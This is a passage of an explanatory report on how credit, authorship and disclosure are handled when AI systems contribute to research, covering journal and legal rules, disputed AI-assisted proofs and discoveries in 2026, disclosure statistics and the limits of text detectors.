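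A mathematician who spends two years proving a theorem by hand has also shown effort and talent, which the credit–blame argument treats as grounds for credit. Under Guo's rule, they get no credit for the proof if a standard tool could have found it. Juhász suggests that people may keep valuing human proofs as human achievements, much as they value handcrafted goods. Guo's rule seems best suited to a narrower purpose. A funder deciding where human time will add most to mathematics should consider what AI can already do. But a university examining a doctoral thesis wants to know what the student can do, and subtracting everything a model could reproduce would leave very little to examine.

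The rule also needs a more exact test of what AI can "reproduce". A model given a precisely stated lemma benefits from the author's work in stating it, and a model trained on the published paper had the answer in its training data. A fair test would use the tools available when the author started and give them only the question the author started with.

### Crediting the decisive step

Guo's rule depends on what AI could have done, whereas Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, want authors to describe what it did. Their guidance is for information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression. It distinguishes between the substantive parts of a proof, such as a construction, a counterexample or a *lemma* (an intermediate result that helps prove a larger one). Even a short lemma from AI may deserve prominent disclosure if it overcame the main obstacle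 to a theorem.

One of their cases shows why length is a poor guide. Three mathematicians, Durcik, Fraccaroli and Roos, wanted to prove an inequality about Boolean functions, which turn strings of zeros and ones into a single zero or one. They reduced it to an inequality in just three real numbers, and GPT models contributed substantially to proving that. Neither the reduction nor the proof of the smaller inequality was useful without the other. If neither side could have finished alone, the removal rule would give each side 100% of the credit, while the Shapley value would give each half, however difficult its step was.

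Tian and Narayanan reject percentage splits altogether. Time spent, amount of text, number of proof steps and originality would each give a different percentage, and some of these measures are highly subjective. A single percentage for a whole paper can also hide differences between its parts. In a paper by Mahdavifar and Beirami, AI systems proved the main theorem under the authors' high-level direction, while the authors chose the constructions and questions for an extension of it.

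The guidance also separates where an argument came from and who checked it. It grades the checking on two scales, one for the reasoning (A) and one for any computation that the proof depends on (N):

| Level | Reasoning (A) | Computation (N) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody has completely checked the essential reasoning | The proof doesn't depend on computation |
| 1 | The authors or their collaborators checked all of it | Ordinary numerical evidence, such as simulations |
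| 2 | An expert from outside the project checked it | A rigorous certificate for a precisely stated finite claim |
| 3 | A proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs, verified it | An independently repeated or formally verified certificate |

A result is only as secure as its weakest essential step. Papailiopoulos used AI agents to calculate, to within a hundredth of a bit, the capacity of a channel that randomly deletes some of the bits sent through it. The computations came with rigorous certificates, which puts them at level N-2. But he wrote that he did not fully understand the proof, so Tian and Narayanan put the reasoning at A-0 and consider the result provisional.

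Checking an AI-written lemma can raise a paper from A-0 to A-1, but the lemma remains AI-assisted. Authors can therefore get credit for verification without getting credit for the idea. Tian and Narayanan expect credit for verifying results, formulating problems and explaining results to matter more as discovery becomes automated. In all 24 results they classified, people had formulated or selected the question, which gives Guo's list some support, at least for now.

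The weakness of the short-lemma guidance is that someone has to decide which step was decisive. The authors know the work best, but they also have the most to gain from describing the AI system's lemma as routine and their own reduction as the breakthrough. Hindsight makes the lemma easier to dismiss, since one that nobody could prove for ten years may look obvious once its proof is written out in half a page. In long conversations with a model, there may be no separate steps to compare, and Tian and Narayanan accept that authors will then have to describe the paper as a whole. They also say that their scheme doesn't allocate credit, so a prize committee that followed it would have a much better description of the work but would still have to decide how to divide the credit.

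The committee could reduce the authors' influence by asking an outside expert to identify the hardest step before the expert learns who or what supplied it.

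## Deciding who is named as author, inventor or discoverer

A byline either includes a name or leaves it out, whereas a prize committee can divide the credit for a theorem into any number of shares. Journals don't list AI systems as authors, and the American copyright and patent offices don't recognize them as authors or inventors, for somewhat different reasons. No such rule covers press releases, so a company can call its model a discoverer in one. Two of the angriest credit disputes of 2026 began with company announcements.

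### Why journals exclude AI systems

In the winter of 2022–2023, some researchers listed ChatGPT as a co-author, and journals had to write policies quickly. *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* describes the range of opinion at the time. Jenkins and Lin argued that an AI system could be an author if it contributed enough, while Thorp argued that researchers should not use such systems to prepare manuscripts at all. Most journals took a position between these two, allowing authors to use AI if they disclose it but not to list it as an author.

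The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, gives the same reason as ICMJE, that AI tools cannot take responsibility for a paper. It adds that they are not legal entities, so they cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement. A newer statement, *AI and authorship*, makes human authors "solely accountable" for everything they submit, including anything an AI system generated, translated or analysed.

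Journals wrote the first of these policies with chatbots in mind. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) ask whether the rule still makes sense for systems that can plan a study, run it and write it up. They imagine a scientist who assigns a project to such an agent and learns two weeks later that the data are in and a draft is ready. The scientist reads the draft, makes some revisions and tells the agent to submit it.

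Resnik and colleagues conclude that an AI research agent isn't an author. On their account, someone is morally responsible for an act only if they caused it, had a duty concerning it and are a *moral agent*, meaning that they understand their duties and can be motivated by them. A three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop caused the damage but isn't morally responsible for it. The parent may be, because they had a duty to supervise the child. An AI research agent is in the child's position, because it causes things to happen but no one can show that it understands or cares about its obligations. Resnik and colleagues also point out that journals ask authors to consent to publication, and they think only a moral agent can validly consent.

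The claim about moral agency is the most disputable part. Resnik and colleagues support it by listing what current systems seem to lack, such as a body, consciousness, a personal history and the capacity for guilt, and they acknowledge that some philosophers set the bar lower. But journals don't test human authors for guilt. A co-author who feels no remorse can still sign a paper, and if the data turn out to be fake, the editor can still write to that person's university. The rule seems easier to defend on the ground that nobody can discipline a model, bar it from submitting again or make it pay for a correction. That argument doesn't depend on what consciousness is, and it would still hold if a model could answer every question about the paper better than its human co-authors.

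Resnik and colleagues leave open the possibility that AI systems could someday be authors, but they reject the suggestion that journals should prepare by admitting them now. They compare it to letting an eight-year-old vote because the child will be an adult in ten years. They also doubt that legal personhood would change much. American corporations have had legal rights for more than 130 years and still can't be inventors, although they can own patents that human inventors transfer to them.

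### What the byline gets wrong

Excluding AI systems from authorship can mislead readers. If the imagined scientist is the only named author, readers will assume that the scientist did the research. The scientist actually chose the project and revised a draft, which might not satisfy ICMJE's requirement of a substantial contribution. If it doesn't, the paper has no eligible author.

Resnik and colleagues reply that people should contribute more from the beginning. For a finished project, they suggest that someone could audit the data, reproduce an experiment or propose another interpretation, though they call this "less than ideal". An independent audit would be worth having, but adding human work to a finished study mainly to qualify someone for the byline would be a bit strange, and readers would still have the wrong idea about where the hypothesis came from.

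In *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, Levy (2024) agrees that AI systems can't be answerable for papers, but argues that authorship in the sciences doesn't require people to be answerable either. On this view, journals could drop responsibility as a criterion. They could keep it and exclude AI, but would then have to revise much of current practice. Or they could require only *local* responsibility, which covers an author's own intellectual contribution and not the whole paper.

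Local responsibility, where each author answers only for their own part of the work, would be a more realistic demand on a statistician who ran one analysis in a large project. An AI system might meet this standard if authors only had to explain their part, but not if they also had to face an investigation when that part proved fraudulent.

Resnik and colleagues answer the general argument by pointing to what happens when data can't be reproduced or someone suspects that an image was fabricated. A mechanic may say that a fuel pump was responsible for a car's loss of power, but people fix or replace the pump rather than blame it. Their answer seems right about accountability. Levy may also be right that journals let many people sign papers they couldn't answer for, but that could equally be a reason to remove honorary authors.

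The rule also makes sense if the byline records who vouches for a paper rather than who did the work. In *AI and Responsible Authorship*, Pennock argues that scientific authorship is less about writing the text than about authorizing the paper as a fair representation of the evidence. On this view, a scientist could be an author without writing any of the paper. That works well for accountability, but readers, hiring committees and prize juries also use bylines to assign credit, and they will keep doing so whatever the byline officially means.

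Agents4Science, an online conference that Stanford researchers organised in October 2025, tried the opposite rule and required an AI system as the first author of every paper. It also used AI reviewers. It received more than 300 submissions and accepted 48. Authors filled in a form about how much people and AI systems each contributed to the hypothesis, experimental design, analysis and writing. Broadly, people were more involved in the hypotheses and designs than in the writing. Readers could learn this only from the forms. The byline was as uninformative as it is under a ban on AI authors, because every paper had to list an AI system first.

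### Listing AI as a contributor

If the forms contain the useful information, a journal could publish them and leave AI off the byline. *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, a position paper on authorship policy, sorts AI contributions into four levels (tool, assistant, collaborator and autonomous discoverer) and matches each to a level of credit. A journal could also use the CRediT roles. An entry for formal analysis would then name the model that ran the analysis and the person who checked it.

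Resnik and colleagues want the methods section, where scientists already describe their microscopes and statistical software, to include the model's name and version and an account of exactly what it did. They also suggest giving each research agent a tracking number, like a microscope's serial number, so that other scientists could find out whether papers produced with a particular agent share an error. But companies keep updating their systems, and it isn't obvious when an updated agent should get a new number.

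Listing AI as a contributor addresses most of the complaint about misleading bylines without implying that a model can be held accountable. It works less well if a whole paper gets a single level of AI involvement. An agent may search a database on its own and then only run code that people asked for, so "collaborator" would describe neither stage. The authors would also choose the level themselves.

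Anthropic can also use an authorship credit for Claude in its advertising, even though Claude can't use the credit to advance a career. A contributor list showing which model ran which analysis is less useful for advertising than a byline. Some software projects have similar concerns about AI co-author tags in code.

### Copyright and patents

US copyright law also excludes machines as authors, but for a different reason. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture with an AI system as its only author, and the Copyright Office refused. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal. It reasoned that Congress wrote the Copyright Act for human authors, because the Act assumes that authors can own property, leave it to their heirs, and die, with protection lasting a set number of years after their death. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case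 in March 2026, so the ruling stands.

Thaler had named no human author, so the court didn't have to decide how much a person must contribute. The Copyright Office addressed that question in a January 2025 report, which concluded that prompts alone don't generally make someone the author of the output, because they mostly convey ideas and the system determines how to express them. A person can still have copyright in their own material if it remains perceptible in the result, in creative changes they make to AI-generated material, or in their creative selection and arrangement of it.

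Copyright protects only part of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*. Kris Kashtanova wrote the story and generated the pictures with Midjourney, an image generator. In 2023 the US Copyright Office registered the text and the selection and arrangement of the words and pictures, but refused to protect the individual pictures. Copying the whole comic would therefore infringe Kashtanova's copyright, but putting one unaltered picture on a poster probably would not.

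Copyright protects expression but not ideas, so the librarian would have rights in most of the memo's wording, and nobody would own the plan for a six-month trial. That is a sensible way to decide who may reprint the memo, but a manager who used copyright to assign credit would overlook most of what the chatbot supplied.

Patents protect inventions, and American law treats as the inventor the person who *conceives* the invention, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working thing. In 2022 the federal appeals court for patent cases also ruled against Thaler, holding that only a human being can be an inventor.

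In November 2025, the US Patent and Trademark Office replaced its February 2024 guidance on AI-assisted inventions. The 2024 version applied a test meant for joint inventors, based on whether each person had contributed significantly to an invention made with AI. The 2025 version treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment, and applies the ordinary test of whether a person conceived the invention. The test for joint inventors now applies only when more than one person is involved.

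Calling the system a tool rules it out as the inventor, but there may be no human inventor either. Suppose a chemist asks a model for a molecule that blocks a certain protein, and the model supplies a complete structure that works. The chemist had a goal, but not a definite idea of the molecule. If no person conceived it, there may be no inventor and therefore no valid patent. A chemist in this position has a strong financial reason to claim the idea, and some would sincerely misremember it as their own, like the participants in the memory experiment.

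### Credit for the Riemann proof

Mathematics has no office that decides who proved a theorem. Levent Alpöge's announcement of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis also named Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says he steered the work, first in an easier setting and then in one where two ideas seemed likely to combine, and that Claude made a key suggestion near the end. Mowshowitz (2026) put the model's name first in the title *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

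The mathematician Christina Pagel similarly describes AI systems proposing strategies, breaking the problem into smaller claims and trying to prove each one, while the human mathematician frames the question and steers. But even one writer can assign credit in different ways without being exactly wrong. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) lists the Erdős unit distance conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture among the problems solved with AI, but credits an OpenAI model with disproving the first and a person, "Anthropic's Alpöge", with disproving the second.

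Journal rules would allow Alpöge, but not Claude, to be named as an author of the Riemann proof. The usual reason is that someone must answer for the work, but here anyone who doubts a step can run a proof checker instead of writing to Alpöge. Alpöge posted four pages of explanation and about 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean, and two Lean organisations endorsed the proof the next day. Pagel writes that no human has read the whole proof, and that Alpöge estimates a readable version would run past 250,000 pages.

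Mathematicians can rely on Lean for much of the work of ensuring accuracy because it checks whether each step follows, but it doesn't check whether somebody else thought of the step first. Pagel thinks the code almost certainly contains new connections between branches of mathematics, or even new techniques, that nobody has found yet. It may also contain other people's ideas in unfamiliar forms. Until mathematicians can read the argument, they can't say in any detail whose work deserves a citation.

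Some mathematicians worry more about companies getting credit than about models getting it. In August 2026, students at the California Institute of Technology announced a "Mathathon", in which 100 teams would use AI to work on open problems. Anthropic had agreed to provide $1 million in computing credits, and OpenAI pledged the same. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that an open letter against the event quickly drew several thousand signatures. Among other things, the signatories feared that "AI companies will take credit for the effort of talented undergrads".

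After talks between the two sides, the organisers decided that teams would look for new proofs of old results, and that some would spend two months writing up their work with mentors. Both AI companies had left by then, and a trading firm and a nonprofit led by the mathematician Terence Tao provided support instead. The new format probably helps the students keep their credit, because a clearer proof of a theorem from 1963 mostly reflects well on whoever clarified it, and gives a sponsor less of a headline than AI solving a famous problem.

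### When an AI result overlaps with someone else's work

A model can repeat other people's ideas without anyone intending it to. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, gave 50 AI-generated research proposals to 13 experts and asked them to look for the sources. The experts judged that 24% either paraphrased the method of an existing paper or borrowed significantly from one. Automated plagiarism detectors were poor at detecting this because the proposals reused ideas but not wording. Models have improved greatly since then, and the rate may well have changed. Experts in that study could at least find the earlier papers, but in two disputes from September 2026, the earlier work was unpublished.

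On September 8 OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time. This was another of the Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on closely related research with Alpöge. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, reports that Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue a direction it learned about from their work, and whether private material from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, could have played a part. Buckmaster also alleged that an OpenAI researcher had pushed to remove Alpöge as an author because Alpöge worked at a competitor.

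OpenAI said the effort began on September 1, after its researchers heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. They set the new model to work on the remaining ones, using roughly 10,000 agents at a cost of millions of dollars. The company denied accessing the two mathematicians' user data for the proof. It said it was unlikely, but couldn't rule out, that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the two approaches appeared to be different. OpenAI said it didn't intend to claim the prize.

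If the approaches differ, that is decent evidence that OpenAI's model didn't copy an argument, but weaker evidence that neither the model nor the people running it got a hint about where to look. The rumours were useful because they suggested that problems of this kind were now worth millions of dollars of computing, but people aren't normally cited for being the subject of a rumour. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a stronger result, in which the equations break down without any external force. That theorem is theirs whatever happened in September, but it doesn't show what OpenAI's model had learned from.

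Three days after the announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter. *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* (Voss, 2026) reports that they criticised AI companies for putting competitive speed ahead of verification, attribution and passing on understanding. Juhász, writing for Proofs and Prompts, says that scooping was already more common than mathematicians like to admit, and that it was sometimes unconscious, as when someone forgets a conversation and later "independently" rediscovers the idea. He compares this to a model with the conversation in its training data, but doesn't suggest that this happened with Navier–Stokes. He wants mathematicians to keep complaints about competition separate from complaints about attribution and breaches of confidence. That seems helpful here, since OpenAI admits to the competition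 and denies the rest.

The other dispute concerns a biology finding that Anthropic announced on September 23 in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). Anthropic said the finding was made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching DNA data. They began with more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that write DNA from an RNA template, and ended with 20 written reports. One described an enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria, with a partner gene and a long run of evenly spaced DNA repeats beside it. The layout resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool.

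Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said a team there had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had published nothing on the repeats, but had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts. "It is essentially the same finding," Mestre told CNN, as quoted in Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). Mestre raised the possibility that Anthropic had trained later models on this material, but didn't accuse the company of deliberately taking it and said there was no way to demonstrate that. Mestre thought it more plausible that human direction and existing knowledge had played a larger part in the search than the announcement implied.

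Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) compares this reply with the company's other statements. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". The technical report says the search ran without human intervention, but that in the later analysis "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". It lists six authors, all people at Anthropic. The company therefore followed the authorship rule in its report but credited Claude with the discovery in its headline.

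Outside scientists disagreed about how much the agents had done. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin called such systems very good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts", and pointed out that four of the report's six authors were senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre, at King's College London, thought something had really changed, because an agent had taken a broad direction and judged for itself what mattered in the data.

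They also disagreed about whether anyone had discovered anything yet. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) describes a widely shared post by a biologist who argued that spotting an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is finding out what it does. Nobody knows what this system does, so by that standard either team, or another lab, could still become its discoverer.

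If noticing the repeats is enough to earn credit, the credit should go to whoever noticed them first. Scientists usually settle this by publication date, which favours Anthropic, but that custom is meant for groups that worked independently. Mestre kept dissertation drafts and analyses in a private Claude account. Dated copies could show what the Copenhagen team knew and when, but not whether any of it had reached the model Anthropic used. To determine that, an outside investigator would need Anthropic's training records.

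## Disclosing AI use in research papers

Journals don't list AI systems as authors, so readers can usually find out what a system did only if the authors tell them elsewhere in the paper. An *AI disclosure* is a statement that someone used AI in a piece of work, with or without details of how. Most leading journals now require one, but very few authors supplied one in the first years of these rules. That may be changing, at least in mathematics.

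### What journals ask for

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) collected the AI policies of 5,114 journals in January 2025, all in the top quarter of their fields by citation ranking. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned authors from using AI, two allowed it without mandatory disclosure, and 1,529 had no identifiable policy. By October 2025, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure, and most of these had previously had no policy. Most journals that require disclosure ask for the statement in the methods section or the acknowledgments. A few ask for it only in a cover letter or on a submission form, where readers won't see it.

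A journal that requires authors to disclose AI use may ask for one sentence or a complete transcript. The Association for Computing Machinery wants all AI chats related to the research, according to Avi Staiman in The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing. IOP Publishing only encourages authors to be transparent, according to *Scientists are failing to disclose their use of AI despite journal mandates* (Physics World, 2026).

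Oxford University Press updated its rules in September 2026. *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (Heaton, 2026) explains that authors must be open about any "significant use" of AI tools and must verify what the tools generate. The Open Library of Humanities similarly requires authors to declare "substantial and known uses" that form part of the research, according to Research Information's *Open Library of Humanities publishes community-informed AI policy*. "Known" is a sensible qualification, since authors may not notice the AI now built into word processors and search engines. The Open Library of Humanities' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2025) doesn't require its journals to publish a declaration with every article.

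The British Journal for the Philosophy of Science (BJPS) took the opposite approach in October 2026. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) by Contributors, Referees, and Editors* (2026) requires authors to declare any AI use, from the first idea to the final wording, in a statement immediately after the abstract. For anything more complex than translation, they must also list the tools, dates and exact prompts so that readers can reconstruct what they did. The journal strongly discourages authors from using AI to generate arguments, proofs or examples, to summarise other people's work, or even to make a paper more readable. The editors are more likely to reject a paper without review the more its authors use AI in these ways. BJPS justifies this by saying that philosophy is "conducted by persons, for persons" and aims at understanding, not only at producing truths. The journal makes some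 allowance for technical work, such as code for formal models.

Since July 2026, the European Journal of International Law (EJIL) has required authors to weigh contributions as well as report them. The authors' intellectual contribution must clearly outweigh that of generative AI, and a paper fails if the AI system's part would have earned a human co-authorship. Niccolò Ridi, in a post listed among EJIL: Talk!'s *Artificial Intelligence* articles, calls the policy "carefully worded and wisely narrow". Akira Kato objects in EJIL: Talk!'s *Generating the New World* (2026) that legal scholars have no settled practice on when a research assistant deserves co-authorship, so outsiders can hardly apply the test to a chatbot. Even collecting the relevant literature involves judgments about what is relevant. Kato seems right about the test. Only the authors could tell an editor what they and the AI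 system each supplied, and the editor would still need to know how much each part was worth.

Like EJIL, other journals want human work to dominate. More than 30 international relations journals have signed IA over AI (2026), a commitment to value "intellectual authorship" over artificial intelligence in what they publish, though each keeps its own detailed policy.

*On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026) reports that Springer Nature has told one journal's editorial board that AI statements will be obligatory for all new submissions by the end of 2026. At present, when a paper has no statement, its authors may have used no AI, thought their use too minor to mention, or hidden it. If everyone must make a statement, an author who wants to hide AI use will have to write something false.

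Journals expect to keep revising these rules. BJPS describes its policy as precautionary and likely to change. On 2 December 2026, *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence* (Routledge, 2026) introduced further revisions for the journal's authors and reviewers.

### What authors disclose

Four counts of how often authors comply produced very different results. He and Bu searched the methods and acknowledgments of 75,172 published papers for statements about AI writing tools, and found 76. *Authors self-disclosed use of artificial intelligence in research submissions* analysed answers to a compulsory question for everyone submitting a manuscript to 49 journals of the BMJ Group, a medical publisher. Ans, Maggio and colleagues (2026), in *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals*, examined articles from 24 journals. De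 Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, checked every new preprint in two branches of mathematics over five days and recorded what any AI statement reported.

| Papers | Period | Source of the disclosure | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75,172 published papers in many fields | 2023 to early 2025 | Methods or acknowledgments | 0.1% |
| 25,114 submissions to BMJ journals | April to November 2024 | Compulsory question | 5.7% |
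| 2,046 medical education articles | January to July 2025 | Published article | 2.5% |
| 152 mathematics preprints | September 2026 | Preprint | 40.1% |

In De Bie's sample, 53 preprints reported using AI for the mathematics and eight only for language, typesetting or figures. Another six reported using no AI, and 85 had no statement about AI use. De Bie thinks that more than 53 probably used AI for the mathematics.

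Asking authors directly whether they used AI seems to increase disclosure. He and Bu found that the disclosure rate had risen to 0.43% by the first quarter of 2025, but the BMJ journals, which asked, got 13 times that rate from manuscripts submitted in 2024. Since papers often take months to appear, the two groups of authors were probably writing at about the same time. Asking is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the BMJ figure covers every kind of AI use and includes manuscripts that the journals later rejected.

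It can't explain De Bie's figure, since those authors disclosed without a journal's form to fill in. Date and field are the likely reasons. In 2024 most researchers found AI models useful mainly for editing. Of the BMJ authors who disclosed AI use, 87% said it had improved their writing, and only 2.2% had used it to analyse data. Of the 61 mathematics preprints that disclosed AI use, 87% reported using it for mathematics. An author may not think to mention a grammar correction but would find it harder to leave out a model that proved a lemma. De Bie's week also came shortly after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, when many mathematicians were thinking about this problem. Nobody has made the same count for mathematics in 2024 or for medicine in late 2026, so it's hard to separate the effect of the date from that of the field.

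### Where the ratio of 40 to one comes from

He and Bu estimated how much AI text a large pool of papers contained by finding the mixture of human-written and AI-written text that best explained the papers' words. For the first quarter of 2025, they divided the estimated AI share by the disclosure rate of 0.43% and got a ratio of about 40 to one, which implies an AI share of roughly 17%. They interpreted the ratio as 40 papers showing signs of AI use for every paper that disclosed it.

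That interpretation treats a share of text as a share of papers. The ratio would be right if AI wrote the whole of 17% of the papers and none of the rest. But if AI wrote about a sixth of every paper, the estimate would be much the same, while the true ratio of users to disclosers would be above 200 to one. The ratio may also overstate how many authors broke a rule, because He and Bu's method can't distinguish generated text from text that AI only polished, which some journals don't ask authors to declare. Their search may also have missed statements in a separate section before the references, where some journals ask for them. The gap is clearly large, but 40 to one is only a rough estimate of its size.

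He and Bu also found that AI text increased just as fast in journals with AI policies as in journals without them. Almost all of the policies only required authors to report AI use, so this increase doesn't mean they failed. It is more worrying that authors subject to a disclosure rule may have disclosed no more often than authors without one. About two-thirds of the 76 disclosures came from journals with policies, and about 70% of all the journals in the study had one, so this would be true if papers were spread fairly evenly across the journals. But the number of disclosures is small, and He and Bu didn't know when each policy had started, so some papers may have been published before the rule existed.

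### Why authors don't disclose

In OUP's 2026 survey of more than 2,600 researchers, 74% were unsure what AI use they should disclose, and only 36% kept records of it. One respondent reacted to the uncertainty by trying to make their AI use undetectable. Clearer forms would help researchers decide what to report, but those who kept no records may no longer know how they used AI.

They also fear the consequences of disclosure. In the same survey, 44% worried that it would harm how others viewed their work. Staiman, who has trained more than 30,000 researchers in using AI, believes this fear is the main reason for non-disclosure, because one hostile editor or reviewer is enough to get a paper rejected. Staiman also owns a company that helps authors prepare manuscripts, and reports a surge in requests to remove the signs of AI from texts. These customers aren't a random sample of researchers,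 but confusion about the rules doesn't explain very well why they would pay to hide their use of AI. Experiments on the AI penalty suggest that the fear is reasonable.

The BJPS rules make the problem worse. Declaring substantial AI use gives the editors grounds to reject a paper, while concealing it risks retraction only if someone finds out. A journal can have good reasons to reject such work, but it shouldn't expect many authors to declare it.

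A third group of authors may see nothing to disclose. Kato describes a general trend among international law journals to exempt minimal uses such as language checking, and De Bie says that in many cases authors don't have to mention language editing, though De Bie still recommends doing so. Some authors who disclose nothing are therefore following the rules, while others have made up their own. One early-career researcher told Staiman that he doesn't report AI help with tasks he could have done himself. That may be a fair way to think about credit, but it doesn't serve readers well. Even if a statistician could have written the code for an analysis, a reader would still want to know that a model wrote it and whether anyone checked it.

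The evidence doesn't show which explanation matters most. The surveys in which 28% to 76% of researchers said they had used AI asked about their work in general, so the difference between those figures and the BMJ figure of 5.7% doesn't measure concealment. Someone who used a chatbot only for a paper last year should answer yes to the survey and no on the form for a new paper. A publisher could test the role of fear by telling a random half of its authors that editors and reviewers would see their answers only after making a decision. If those authors disclosed much more AI use than the rest, fear would be a large part of the problem.

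### The case for asking less

Some researchers would abolish disclosure rules. A commenter on Staiman's article argued that publishers should judge papers on their quality, and asked "who cares about AI use?" if a submission is good and original. Another pointed out that authors are responsible for every word anyway and can't blame AI for mistakes. This is true under the ICMJE rules, so a journal doesn't need a disclosure to hold anyone accountable.

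Disclosure rules also burden honest authors more than dishonest ones, because honest authors spend hours documenting how they used AI and then risk a biased review. It is also getting harder to define what counts as AI. Staiman asks whether researchers must now disclose Google Scholar Labs but not ordinary Google Scholar. Kato worries that other journals will copy strict policies from prominent ones and hold back useful changes in how scholars work. The international lawyer Jean d'Aspremont (2026), in *Against the Suspicion of Machines*, wants academia to stop what the subtitle calls a "witch-hunt".

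Editors reply that they need the information to review papers properly. Writing for the medical publisher JMIR Publications, Leung (2026) compares AI disclosure with statements about funding and conflicts of interest in *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality*. If reviewers know what AI did, where, and who verified the results, they can spend their limited time on the parts most likely to be wrong. When AI generated, processed or analysed the data, JMIR wants its use described in the methods section, alongside the other instruments. Staiman sympathises with judging papers on their output, but gives the commenters a similar answer, that even good reviewers can't see some of the problems AI causes, particularly in the underlying data.

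Leung's argument is convincing for data and analysis but much less so for grammar, because learning that a chatbot changed some punctuation doesn't help a reviewer decide where to look for problems. Leung advises authors to disclose whenever they are in doubt, but if they all did, the important disclosures would be hard to find among the trivial ones. A better rule might cover only AI use that could have introduced an error readers can't see or that supplied an idea readers will otherwise credit to the authors. This would exempt routine language editing but not a model-written proof, however short. Authors would still have to decide whether an idea was important enough to mention, and they aren't neutral judges of that.

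### A poor statement and a good one

Suppose three researchers study whether heart patients who live alone return to hospital more often than others. An LLM called NoteReader reads 4,000 discharge notes and labels each patient as living alone or not. ChatGPT suggests analysing patients over 80 separately and later corrects the paper's grammar. The researchers could write:

> We used ChatGPT to edit this manuscript. We reviewed the output and take full responsibility for the content.

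This disclosure is true and would look normal in a journal, but it omits the only AI use that could have changed the result. Ans and colleagues found that disclosures averaged 43 words, and that authors typically named the tool and accepted responsibility but described the use superficially, most often as "editing" or "translation". They call this kind of disclosure "safe" and suggest that it may be "more performative than informative".

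The same researchers could instead write:

> On 3–7 March 2026, we used NoteReader 2.1, an LLM, to label 4,000 discharge notes according to whether the patient lived alone. Two of us labelled a random 400 of them by hand without seeing its labels. We disagreed with it on 28 notes, including 19 for care-home residents whom it had labelled as living alone. We corrected these 28 labels but did not check the other 3,600 notes. ChatGPT corrected grammar and suggested the separate analysis of patients over 80, which we had not planned. We wrote the analysis code ourselves. The supplement contains our prompts.

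From this disclosure, a reviewer can work out that about 170 more care-home residents are in the wrong group if the unchecked notes have the same error rate. Those residents may return to hospital more or less often than people who live alone, so the reviewer can ask the authors to search the remaining notes for care homes. The reviewer also knows to treat the result for over-80s with caution, because the authors didn't decide on that analysis in advance.

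De Bie recommends that mathematicians disclose which AI model they used, for which theorem or lemma, and whether they used it for exploration, proof or review. Some of the mathematicians De Bie contacted refused to name their model. De Bie also recommends disclosing financial support from AI companies and priority access to their models.

People are bad at remembering where ideas came from, so the researchers would need a dated note from March to write the sentence about the over-80s accurately in September.

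### What a text detector can show

If authors don't disclose AI use, journals could try to detect it. A *text detector* is a program that estimates whether AI wrote a passage. How far an editor can trust it depends on its accuracy and on how common AI-written papers are. Suppose a detector flags 90% of AI-written papers and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. Here is what it would do with 10,000 papers:

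| | If AI wrote 30% | If AI wrote 2% |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written papers | 3,000 | 200 |
| Correct flags (90% of these) | 2,700 | 180 |
| Human-written papers | 7,000 | 9,800 |
| False alarms (1% of these) | 70 | 98 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 97.5% | 65% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. But when few papers are AI-written, a 1% error rate on the many human-written ones produces enough false alarms that about one in three accused authors is innocent.

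Rates this low do occur. Leiter Reports' *How often is AI being used* (2026) describes a check by Julian Nyarko, who ran the detector Pangram on 273 articles that top law reviews published in 2025. Pangram detected some sign of AI in nine of them (3.3%) and estimated that AI had written more than 5% of the words in only five. Pangram's error rates may be lower than those in the example, but with a 1% false-alarm rate, about three of the nine flags would be mistakes, and nobody could tell which ones from the flags alone.

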